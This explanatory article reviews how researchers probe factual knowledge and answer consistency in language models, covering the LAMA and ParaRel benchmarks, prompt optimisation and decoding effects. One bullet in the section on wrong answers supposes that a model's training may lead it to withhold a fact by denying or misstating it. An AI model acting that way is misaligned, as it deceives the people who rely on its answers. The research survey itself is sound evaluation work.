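# Factual consistency across domains in language models, and how to find out what they know from their answers

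## How a fact is put to a language model

A language model is factually consistent when its answers agree with one another. A consistent model names the same capital of France however the question is worded, and its answer to a question that combines two facts agrees with its answers about each fact separately. Real models are often inconsistent. A model can name the singer of a song and name that singer's mother, but give the wrong name when asked for the mother of the song's singer. Most people who test for such failures see only the model's text output, so they also have to work out from its answers which facts it holds.

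### From probabilities to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, set out the usual arithmetic. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

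$$p(\mathbf{w}) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1),$$

and each factor comes out of the network's last step,

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1) = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b}).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the preceding text. Such numbers are called activations, and they change with every input. $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are among the model's weights, which are learned in training and stay the same from one question to the next. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one.

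To get an answer from these probabilities, software chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, temperature ranges from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. An ordinary reply is therefore one of many the model could have produced.

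Greedy decoding and sampling can give opposite impressions of what the same model knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns 45% probability to a wrong name, 40% to the right one and the rest to other wrong names. Greedy decoding returns the wrong name every time. Sampling at temperature 1 returns the right name in 40% of draws on average, and a batch of eight draws includes it at least once about 98% of the time. If the 45% and 40% were swapped, greedy decoding would make the model look flawless, while sampling would return a wrong name 55% of the time.

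Published benchmark scores can depend on the decoding method. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports a notable gap between greedy decoding and the average of repeated samples on most of the benchmarks it compares. Greedy decoding scored higher on most benchmarks, but sampling scored higher on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following.

A single reply can also hide that the model has no settled answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Someone who had asked only once would have received a precise and confident date.

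So careful testers ask each question several times. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses to each question at temperature 1 and counted a question as passed only if more than half of the gradable responses were right. Fixing the randomness is less dependable. OpenAI has offered a "seed" setting meant to make repeated requests return the same result, but the company does not guarantee this and now marks the setting as deprecated.

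### Triples, hops and chains

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). To test it, they give the model the subject and relation and ask for the object. Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it could fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___", a format called a cloze prompt. Others ask a question, such as "Where was Dante born?" Some facts don't fit neatly into a triple. Calderon and colleagues, who took their facts from Wikipedia articles, instead used statements that link two entities in whatever way the article does.

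A closed-book question comes without documents or a search tool, so the model has to answer from its weights. In an example from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), a model given the sentences "The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula" and "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Lula". This tests whether the model can use a text it is given. Without those two sentences, the model has to supply both facts itself to complete the same prompt.

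The prompt without its supporting sentences is a two-hop question, a hop being one factual step. It rests on two triples:

- (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder)
- (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula)

The object of the first triple is the subject of the second, which makes the pair a chain. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the hops and that the prompt never names. Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so that the question becomes

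$$\text{mother}(\text{singer}(\text{Superstition})) = \text{mother}(\text{Stevie Wonder}) = \text{Lula}.$$

For this to work, every relation must return one value. Testers therefore use only triples whose object is the only correct one, or at least the best known. A question about the child of a singer with several children would have several right answers, so a tester could not grade it cleanly.

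The matching one-hop prompt is "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It has the same correct answer as the two-hop prompt but needs one fact fewer. Much of the testing of chains relies on such comparisons, because a model that completes the short prompt correctly and the long one wrongly can produce the final fact. A tester still has to check whether the model knows who sang "Superstition" before concluding that it failed to combine the two facts. These facts also come from different domains, or subject areas, namely popular music and family biography, and other chains link domains that are less closely related.

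### What a tester can see

The formula for the next token also distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With answers-only access, a tester chooses the prompts and reads the tokens that come back. At the next level, the tester also sees the token probabilities, which are the output of the softmax. With internal access, the tester can also read the weights, record the activations $\mathbf{h}_t$ while the network processes a question, or change the weights and ask again.

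The names for these levels of access are not used uniformly in the literature. "Black-box" nearly always means answers only, but the meaning of "grey-box" varies more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts access to sampling probabilities and access to activations as grey-box, and reserves "white-box" for full access, including weights and the ability to retrain. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means holding the records of a deployed system, such as logs and system prompts, with no view into the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to probabilities and access to weights as separate kinds, both stronger than black-box access. For factual knowledge, *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) divides tests into those that prompt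 the model and those that examine its internal representations.

Each higher level of access to a model reduces guesswork. If the model gives a right answer a probability of 1%, a tester who reads eight sampled replies has about an 8% chance of seeing it at least once. With 128 replies, the most that OpenAI's interface will return for a single prompt, the chance rises to about 72%. Someone who can read the full list of token probabilities can see the 1% immediately. Access to the model's activations can help further, because they sometimes reveal hidden knowledge better than any score computed from token probabilities.

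Outside users of the strongest commercial models mostly have the lowest level of access, and sometimes a restricted version of it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports neither custom temperature values nor log probabilities (token probabilities on a logarithmic scale), according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support both, but only when the user switches off the reasoning they generate before an answer, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Astra's reasoning cannot be switched off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature and related sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so users cannot request greedy decoding from it. The evidence for Google's models is weaker. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports that Gemini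 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

The reasoning is also largely hidden. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, users get a readable summary of the model's thinking if they request one, and otherwise an empty field. On a question with several hops, a tester who receives "Lula" may therefore be unable to tell whether the model first wrote out "Stevie Wonder" or reached the answer without writing that step. Users can, however, turn the thinking off, except at the two highest effort settings.

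Models whose weights anyone can download have none of these restrictions, and much of the research that looks inside a network uses them. But, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the results of querying a system are faithful to how it would behave in practice. Querying also allows the same test on every model, open or closed, which is why Calderon and colleagues defined their measures of knowledge entirely in terms of observable behaviour.

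### What a wrong answer can mean

Suppose a model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the wrong name. Four different things could have happened:

- The model never stored one of the two facts.
- It stores both, but does not recall one of them in response to this wording.
- It recalls each fact when someone asks for it separately, but does not combine the two.
- Its training has led it to withhold a fact, by denying it or by misstating it.

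The first explanation probably applies best to facts that appear rarely in the training text. No general pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model has to guess any birthday it hasn't retained. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one fresh from its initial training on text) to make up at least 20% of birthdays. They also argue that the usual scoring of tests encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns a point while a blank or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guesses are worded as confidently as recalled facts, so they are hard to spot by reading.

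A model that fails to answer a question correctly may still have stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues give the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model may fail to answer "Oasis" but reply correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig. An accuracy score counts the first reply as an error without distinguishing a missing fact from one the model failed to recall. The distinction matters because a missing fact requires more training data or a larger model, whereas a failure of recall requires changes to the later stages of training or to how people use the model.

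The third explanation is simple to test, at least in principle, by asking for the singer, then for the singer's mother, and then asking the combined question. Yang and colleagues note that models often fail questions with several hops even when they can answer a single-hop part. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar check on a different kind of error, in which a prompt supports one answer but a strong association from training favours another. When they test whether a model can tell similar scientists apart, they add separate factual questions, which help show whether the model lacked the information it needed or had it but followed the wrong association.

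Asking for each fact separately does not distinguish between the other three explanations. A model that never stored the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, one that cannot recall it from this question, and one trained to misstate it can all return the same wrong name. Telling them apart requires asking with other wordings and in other contexts, and sometimes examining the model's internals. The sections below cover failures of combination, then failures of recall, then withholding. Every test in them has to rule out the possibility that the model never stored the fact.

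### Consistent and wrong

Agreement among answers is easier to measure than truth because it needs no answer key, but it is a weaker property. A model that completes both "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" and the two-hop prompt with the same wrong name is perfectly consistent. Yang and colleagues measure consistency in this sense, by comparing the model's probabilities for completing the two-hop prompt with its probabilities for completing the one-hop prompt, without using the true answer.

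Repeating a question does not protect against this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered "2" or "3" every time. The correct number is one, so a tester who trusted the majority answer would have recorded a wrong number. Counting letters does not test stored facts, but a model can repeat a false birthplace just as consistently.

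## Fill-in-the-blank prompts and their templates

To survey what a language model knows, a tester has to ask about thousands of facts, and writing a separate sentence for each would take too long. Testers usually use templates instead. A template is a sentence pattern for one relation that fits many subjects. For example, "X was born in ___" yields a cloze prompt for Dante, Mozart or anyone else whose birthplace is on record. But the score then depends on the template as well as the model.

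### The LAMA probe

The best-known test of this kind is LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its largest part, T-REx, has 34,039 triples covering 41 relations from Wikidata, an open database of structured facts. A smaller part, Google-RE, has 5,527 facts about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. The rest is 11,458 commonsense facts, such as "ravens can fly", and 305 quiz-like questions that the researchers rewrote as sentences with a gap.

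Testing a T-REx fact takes three steps:

1. Put the subject into the relation's template, which the researchers wrote by hand, and leave a gap for the object: "iPod Touch is produced by ___".
2. Have the model compute a probability for each of about 21,000 candidate tokens in the gap.
3. Score the fact 1 if the right object, here "Apple", has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

The candidates are the tokens that appear in every tested model's vocabulary. Without a shared list, a model with a larger vocabulary would face a harder task. If several objects are correct, as with the countries that border France, the testers remove the other correct ones before ranking the one being tested.

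The resulting measure is called precision at 1, or P@1. For a template $t_r$ and a subject $s$, the model's answer is the top-ranked candidate,

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o' \in V} P(o' \mid t_r(s)),$$

and the score is the share of right answers within each relation, averaged over the relations. For the 41 relations of T-REx,

$$\text{P@1} = \frac{1}{41}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{c_{41}}{n_{41}}\right),$$

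where $c_i$ is the number of right answers among the $n_i$ facts for relation $i$.

The best model in the 2019 comparison was BERT-large, with 340 million parameters. BERT learns by restoring masked words in a text, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. It scored 32.3% on T-REx. A conventional program that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT's result was striking at the time because it answered without seeing those sentences. But a program that always gave the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

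The average also hides large differences between relations. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capitals, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as shared borders. Across T-REx, BERT-large ranked the right object among its top ten candidates about 60% of the time.

Petroni and colleagues called these scores a lower bound on what a model knows. They had found that changing the template raised or lowered the same model's score on some relations. They defended using only one template per relation by analogy with databases, where a search for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the relation is stored as "works-for". A model may have learned a fact from sentences unlike the template, so a wrong answer shows only that the model failed with that wording.

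### Searching for better prompts

If a single template underestimates what a model knows, a tester can look for better ones. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, did this in two ways. They mined prompts from Wikipedia by finding sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact and keeping the words that connect the two. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They used Wikidata facts that did not overlap with LAMA to find which prompts worked best.

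Small changes in wording had large effects. BERT ranked Intel first for "DirectX is developed by ___" but correctly ranked Microsoft first for "___ released the DirectX". Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a template about sporting positions raised accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. The largest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "X is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "X who converted to ___". Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, later found that much of this apparent ignorance about religion likely came from a grammatical mismatch, since LAMA's answer key lists religions as nouns, such as "Islam", while the original template calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic".

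Jiang and colleagues also combined prompts. For each candidate object $y$, they added up the log probabilities from all the prompts $t_i$, with weights $w_i$ learned from the training facts:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i).$$

Here $x$ is the subject. Adding log probabilities gives an object a low score if even one heavily weighted prompt makes it very unlikely. On T-REx, the best single prompt per relation raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%, and the weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9%.

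Researchers then let a program write the prompts. *AutoPrompt* (2020) starts with a row of placeholder tokens between the subject and the gap. It then repeatedly swaps one token for another that should make the right answers in a training set more probable. The results are often gibberish, such as a prompt for citizenship that contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement to use words. Their method, OptiPrompt, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a few input vectors, the lists of numbers that normally stand for words. With the smaller BERT-base, hand-written templates scored 31.1% on T-REx, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%.

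### Prompts that supply the answer

These gains might not mean that BERT knew more than earlier tests had shown. A search that uses known facts to choose a prompt could also pick up patterns in those facts. Zhong and colleagues showed that Wikidata contains such patterns, so some people's birthplaces can help predict those of others.

They first trained two simple classifiers on the facts AutoPrompt had used, with no language model involved. One always gave the most common object for each relation and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other also counted which words in a subject's name went with which objects, and it scored 24.6%. It reached 59.6% on the relation "member of", apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. It reached 62.0% on "manufacturer", because names such as "BMW M Coupe" contain the answer.

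Next they searched for prompts on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any right answer must come from the search. OptiPrompt still got some right answers from it. AutoPrompt got none, but it got some when only the network's input vectors were random. Most of the right answers in these tests were the most common object. AutoPrompt's search also produced this result on the real BERT. For the relation "position held", it found a prompt containing "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", to which BERT answered "bishop" for every subject in the test.

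The researchers then split LAMA's T-REx facts in two. The easy facts were the 10,546 that a model could get right from the training facts alone, either with the word-counting classifier or with a randomised BERT retrained on those facts. The other 23,493 were hard. BERT-base scored as follows:

| Prompts | Hard facts | Easy facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3% | 41.5% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 25.6% | 47.0% |
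| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written templates on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its advantage may have come from the training facts. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point gain on hard facts is better evidence of knowledge that the hand-written templates had missed. Neither figure is conclusive, because BERT may know many of the easy facts and some hard facts may follow patterns that the classifiers did not detect.

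An optimised prompt can make answers worse, as BERT's answers to one hard question show. When asked where Snowdon is located with the hand-written template, BERT answered "Wales". This counted as wrong because LAMA's answer key lists the continent, Europe. With both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, BERT answered "Antarctica", which is the right answer for 72% of the subjects in that relation.

*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, allows for two explanations of the gains from optimised prompts. The prompts may be closer to the model's training text, or they may fit the distribution of answers. The tester would have found more knowledge only in the first case.

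Hand-written templates also bias a model's answers. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tested for this by masking the subject as well as the object, as in "___ was born in ___", so that the model had to fill the second gap from the template's wording alone. For most relations, the resulting probabilities correlated strongly with those the model gave when the subject was included. The paper calls this "guided guessing", meaning that the template suggests a set of likely answers and the subject shifts the choice only moderately.

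A model can also make a good guess from a name. Zhong and colleagues recount that Nina Poerner and colleagues noticed BERT tends to give Rome as the birthplace of people with Italian-sounding names. Poerner's group made a harder version of the test, LAMA-UHN, by removing facts that could be guessed from names. On its T-REx facts, BERT-base with hand-written templates scores 21.8%, slightly below the 23.8% for always giving the most common object.

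This weakens the claim that a LAMA score is a lower bound on a model's knowledge. If some right answers are guesses, the score can overstate the model's knowledge of particular subjects while also missing facts that another prompt would have retrieved. Masking the subject is an easy way to check for overstatement, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

### Solved examples in the prompt

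A tester can also clarify a template by putting a few completed sentences in front of it. Adolphs and colleagues illustrate this with Rodmarton, an English village. Given "Rodmarton is a ___", BERT-large ranked "farmer" first. After a sentence saying that an airport is an airport, its top two answers were "town" and "village". After "Nantmor is a village", it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. The airport example is better evidence that this method works, because it shows what kind of answer belongs in the blank without containing the word "village", which the model may have partly copied from the Nantmor example.

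When the prompt included ten examples with subjects similar to the one being queried, BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. The relations that improved most were mainly ambiguous ones, such as "is a" and "located in". On Google-RE, the same method lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had guessed many of its correct birthplaces and places of death from people's names, and that the examples interfered with this guessing.

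### Average, maximum and oracle accuracy

In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) built MyriadLAMA, a dataset with 4,100 templates for LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five templates per relation, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and asked human reviewers to remove poor ones. The dataset also varies the subject's name, giving an average of about 263 prompts per subject-relation pair. ParaRel, an earlier hand-written collection that the next section covers, has about seven per fact.

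With so many prompts, a model no longer has a single score. Zhao and colleagues report three:

- Average accuracy is the mean over all templates.
- Maximum accuracy uses the template that works best for each relation.
- Oracle accuracy counts a fact as known if at least one prompt for it produces the right answer.

An invented example with one relation, four facts and three templates shows how they differ. The cells give the model's answers, with the right ones in bold.

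| Fact | "X was born in ___" | "X's birthplace is ___" | "X is a native of ___" | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante, Florence | **Florence** | **Florence** | Warsaw | Yes |
| Mozart, Salzburg | **Salzburg** | Vienna | Warsaw | Yes |
| Marie Curie, Warsaw | Paris | Paris | **Warsaw** | Yes |
| Einstein, Ulm | Berlin | Munich | Warsaw | No |
| Accuracy | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Average accuracy is (50 + 25 + 25) / 3, or about 33%. Maximum accuracy is 50%, from the first template. Oracle accuracy is 75%, because three of the four facts have at least one right answer.

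The real results, in percent, look similar when the prompt contains no solved examples. The rows marked "four" have four solved examples that use the same template as the question:

| Model | Examples | Average | Maximum | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 33.9 | 65.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Four | 66.2 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Four | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |
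| Phi-3 small | None | 42.6 | 68.3 | 86.4 |
| Phi-3 small | Four | 66.1 | 71.8 | 83.5 |

Without examples, choosing the best template for each relation adds 26 to 37 points to average accuracy. With four examples, it adds only five or six. The gap between maximum and oracle accuracy shrinks less, from 16–18 points to 9–12, so even with examples no single template per relation retrieves everything. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different templates work best for different facts, and that a varied set of prompts reveals more than one carefully tuned prompt.

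They treat oracle accuracy as an approximate upper limit on the facts a model holds, but lucky answers also raise it. In the invented table, the third template produces "Warsaw" for everyone, which happens to be correct for Marie Curie. Without that template, oracle accuracy would drop to 50%. Real templates can be almost as one-sided. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text, "science" received an average probability of 8.3% across the templates for one relation, but 52.8% with a template that begins "___ contains X". With hundreds of prompts per fact, some right answers will come from such biases. A tester could estimate how many by running the same prompts with the subject removed and computing oracle accuracy again. The difference between the two figures would be a better guide to the model's knowledge of particular subjects than oracle accuracy alone.

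### Natural sentences instead of templates

Another option, template-free probing, is to blank out a word in sentences that people have written. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on 16 models and ten datasets. For T-REx and Google-RE, each fact had both a template prompt and a matching Wikipedia sentence.

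The models scored much higher with the natural sentences than with the templates. Average accuracy over the 16 models was 21% with natural sentences and 11% with templates on T-REx, and 9.4% and 2.5% on Google-RE. BERT-large had the largest drop, on T-REx, where it scored 30% with templates. Its score there with natural sentences is 56% in the paper's results table but 72% in the running text.

The type of prompt also affected the rankings. BERT-large came first on T-REx and Google-RE with both natural sentences and templates, but RoBERTa-large, another model of BERT's type, ranked seventh on T-REx with natural sentences and twelfth with templates. A tester using only one method could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which of two mid-ranked models knows more.

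The pattern was similar in medicine and biology. Shaier and colleagues built a set of 88,666 sentences from research abstracts, each with a chemical or gene name blanked out. They used only abstracts submitted after December 2021, so that no tested model had seen them in training. The models averaged 18% on the chemicals and 12% on the genes, compared with about 1% and 0.2% on two biomedical template sets. This comparison is rough because the template sets contain different facts. The top ranks were more stable than in the general tests. PubMedBERT came first with both methods, followed by two other models, and all three were trained only on biomedical text.

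Part of the difference is probably that templates encourage repetition. Models often gave the same answers for different subjects when the surrounding words stayed the same, and did so less with natural sentences. But natural sentences also contain extra clues. "Tan Jiexi (born ___)" could take a place or a date, while "born December 2, ___ in Shenzhen" can only take a year. One of the gene sentences mentions the amyloid precursor protein and chromosome 21 before asking for the gene, so a model with enough background knowledge could infer the answer from the context. And when the sentence comes from Wikipedia, a model trained on Wikipedia may have memorised it. Shaier and colleagues recommend natural sentences for estimating how much a model knows, but they also advise using several methods, because templates and natural sentences may measure different kinds of knowledge.

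### What carries over to chat models

Chat models generate text from left to right, so unlike BERT, they cannot directly fill a gap in the middle of a sentence. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model to predict the missing word and answer in one word. Without examples, Llama 3 8B gave a one-word answer only 16% of the time. With four examples in the same template, it did so 92% of the time. Some of the benefit of examples may therefore come from showing the model the format. The format can't explain all of the benefit, because Phi-3 small already gave one-word answers 89% of the time without examples, and adding them still raised its average accuracy by 23 points.

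With four examples, Llama 2 7B averaged 66.2%, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 59.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training partly erased factual knowledge, but the scores are also consistent with the tuned model still storing those facts and failing to recall them.

The other obstacle is access to the model. LAMA's ranking and the weighted combinations of prompts require token probabilities, and the searches behind AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt require the model's internals. A tester who can see only the model's answers can still use many templates, solved examples and controls that omit the subject, but has to judge each reply as text.

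Exact matching is a poor way to score answers. Even in LAMA, it marked BERT-large wrong for answering that the English bulldog is a subclass of "dogs" instead of "dog", and that an Australian politician belonged to the "Labour" party instead of "Labor". Zhao and colleagues reduce words to their dictionary forms and accept any reply that contains the right answer, so "a guitar" and "guitars" both pass. But "Paris or Lyon" would also pass if the answer were Paris.

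Longer answers are even harder to match. LAMA allowed only single-token objects, which ruled out many names and titles. Shaier and colleagues allowed longer ones by having each model rank a list of possible names, but the length of the list affected the score. When they expanded the list for LAMA's quiz-like questions from 303 names to 8,827, the same models' average accuracy on the same questions fell from 17% to 8.7%.

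Testers can avoid the list by letting the model write its answer freely. Many then give the question, the reference answer and the model's reply to a second language model, which decides whether the two answers agree. This grader can recognise that "the Dutch capital" means Amsterdam, which string matching can't. But it also makes mistakes, and its verdicts can depend on its instructions. Testers therefore need to check a sample by hand and use the same grader for every model they compare.

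Completion tasks are still used in 2026. The WikiProfile benchmark of Calderon and colleagues uses one to test whether a model has stored a fact at all. HellaSwag, an older test in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage, is also still used, and wording still affects its results. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewrote only the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. In models with one to eight billion parameters, accuracy fell by about 6 to 10% on HellaSwag and by 12 to 13% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. These drops cannot reflect missing facts, because the questions and right answers had not changed. The paper reports the same sensitivity in frontier models.

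## Consistency when the same fact is asked in different ways

Asking a model for the same fact in many wordings shows how often it is right and how often its answers agree. This agreement is called consistency, whether or not the answers are true.

### Counting agreeing pairs

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way to measure consistency. Its dataset, ParaRel, adds paraphrases to LAMA's templates, giving 328 templates across 38 relations. For example, the templates for the network that first broadcast a series include "X originally aired on ___" and "X premiered on ___". The consistency score uses only the 31 relations in which each subject should have a single correct object, such as a place of birth.

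The score is the share of template pairs that produce the same answer. If a fact has $n$ templates and the model's answers are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a_j],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose four paraphrases about *Seinfeld* produce the answers NBC, NBC, ABC and NBC. Four answers form six pairs. The three pairs among the NBC answers agree, and the three that include ABC do not, so consistency is 50%. The correct network is NBC, but the calculation makes no use of that fact. The answers ABC, ABC, NBC and ABC would also score 50%.

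ParaRel takes the model's highest-ranked object from a list of candidates, which requires token probabilities. A tester who can see only the answers can compare written replies instead, but sampling alone causes some disagreement. The invented model from earlier gives one wrong name a probability of 45% and the right name 40%, so two sampled replies to the same prompt would agree only a little over a third of the time. Greedy decoding removes most of this noise. If a provider doesn't offer it, a tester can repeat each wording several times and check whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

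### Results from BERT to GPT-4.1

The most consistent model in the 2021 study was BERT-large, at 61%. It scored 92% on capitals but only 44% on ownership. It correctly answered "Amsterdam" when asked where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born, but "Madagascar" for "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" and "Luxembourg" for "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person". Consistency was higher for facts the model got right with at least one template (65%) than for facts it got right with none (48%), so agreement among answers is weak evidence of knowledge.

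Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, tested whether larger models or access to documents would improve consistency. They first cleaned the dataset because some of its "single-answer" facts had two answers. For example, it listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD. The cleaned version, ParaRel*, has 21,830 facts in 30 relations. In the results below, accuracy is measured only on LAMA's original template.

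| Model | Consistency | Accuracy | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, no retrieval | 60% | 41% | 24% |
| Atlas-base, with retrieval | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Atlas-large, with retrieval | 77% | 81% | 47% |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger added only four points of consistency. Atlas, which looks up 20 Wikipedia passages for each question, was 14 points more consistent with them than without. Part of that gain could come from Atlas's training, which prepared it to work with passages. But T5-base, which Atlas-base was developed from, scored 59% without passages, so retrieval probably accounts for most of the gain. Even with Wikipedia available, Atlas-large gave the right answer with every template for fewer than half of the facts.

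Newer chat models still change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, of which GPT-4.1 was probably the strongest, on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They had GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 13, paraphrase each question, and used deterministic decoding so that sampling could not cause the differences. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 37.4% on average across all wordings.

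Many changes cancel out in these averages. Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's grade on each original SimpleQA question with its most common grade across the paraphrases. Accuracy differed by only 2.3 points, but the grade differed for 21.8% of the questions. For 39.8% of the questions, the paraphrases produced at least two different grades. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that grades on individual facts are stable, and such results need not conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that phrasing had no significant effect on WikiProfile.

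This measure differs from ParaRel's because it compares grades ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted"), so two different wrong names count as agreement, while a wrong name and a refusal count as disagreement. GPT-3.5 was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority vote. Even if it got no question right both ways, changes to or from a correct answer could account for at most 15.9 of the 21.8 points, so the rest must be changes between answering wrongly and not answering.

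### Where agreement misleads

A program that always answers with the most common object, whatever the subject, scores 100% on ParaRel's consistency measure but 23% on accuracy. Real models sometimes behave similarly. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show, although the product's name contains the right answer. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) reports that a multilingual version of BERT was about as consistent in Japanese (52%) as in English (53%), but its accuracy was 15% in Japanese and 35% in English. Part of its Japanese consistency came from repeating one common wrong token.

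Training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities for paraphrases, while continuing its usual training to fill in missing words. On relations they had not used in training, consistency rose from 58% to 64% and accuracy from 46% to 47%. Without the fill-in training, consistency reached 81%, but accuracy fell to 17%.

The simplest protection is to count a fact only if the model gets it right in every wording, as in the last column of the table above, but this requires an answer key. Without one, a tester can at least compare answers across subjects. If a model gives the same birthplace for Dante, Mozart and Marie Curie, its agreement across paraphrases is not evidence that it knows where each of them was born.

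Paraphrases that differ slightly in meaning can make a model look inconsistent when it hasn't contradicted itself. "Was born in" suits a city, while "is native to" may suggest a country, so it is not a contradiction to answer "Amsterdam" to one and "the Netherlands" to the other. Elazar and colleagues accept this in their definition of consistency, but their score counts only identical answers as agreement. The candidate birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland. Hagström and colleagues found that such overlaps, as well as unnatural phrasing such as "died at Edinburgh", affected the consistency of every model they tested.

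To exclude paraphrases that changed a question's meaning, Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if one model judged that it asked for the same information and another judged that each wording implied the other. Human reviewers then checked about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement depending on the benchmark. A few faulty paraphrases probably remain, but too few to explain why grades changed on more than a fifth of the questions.

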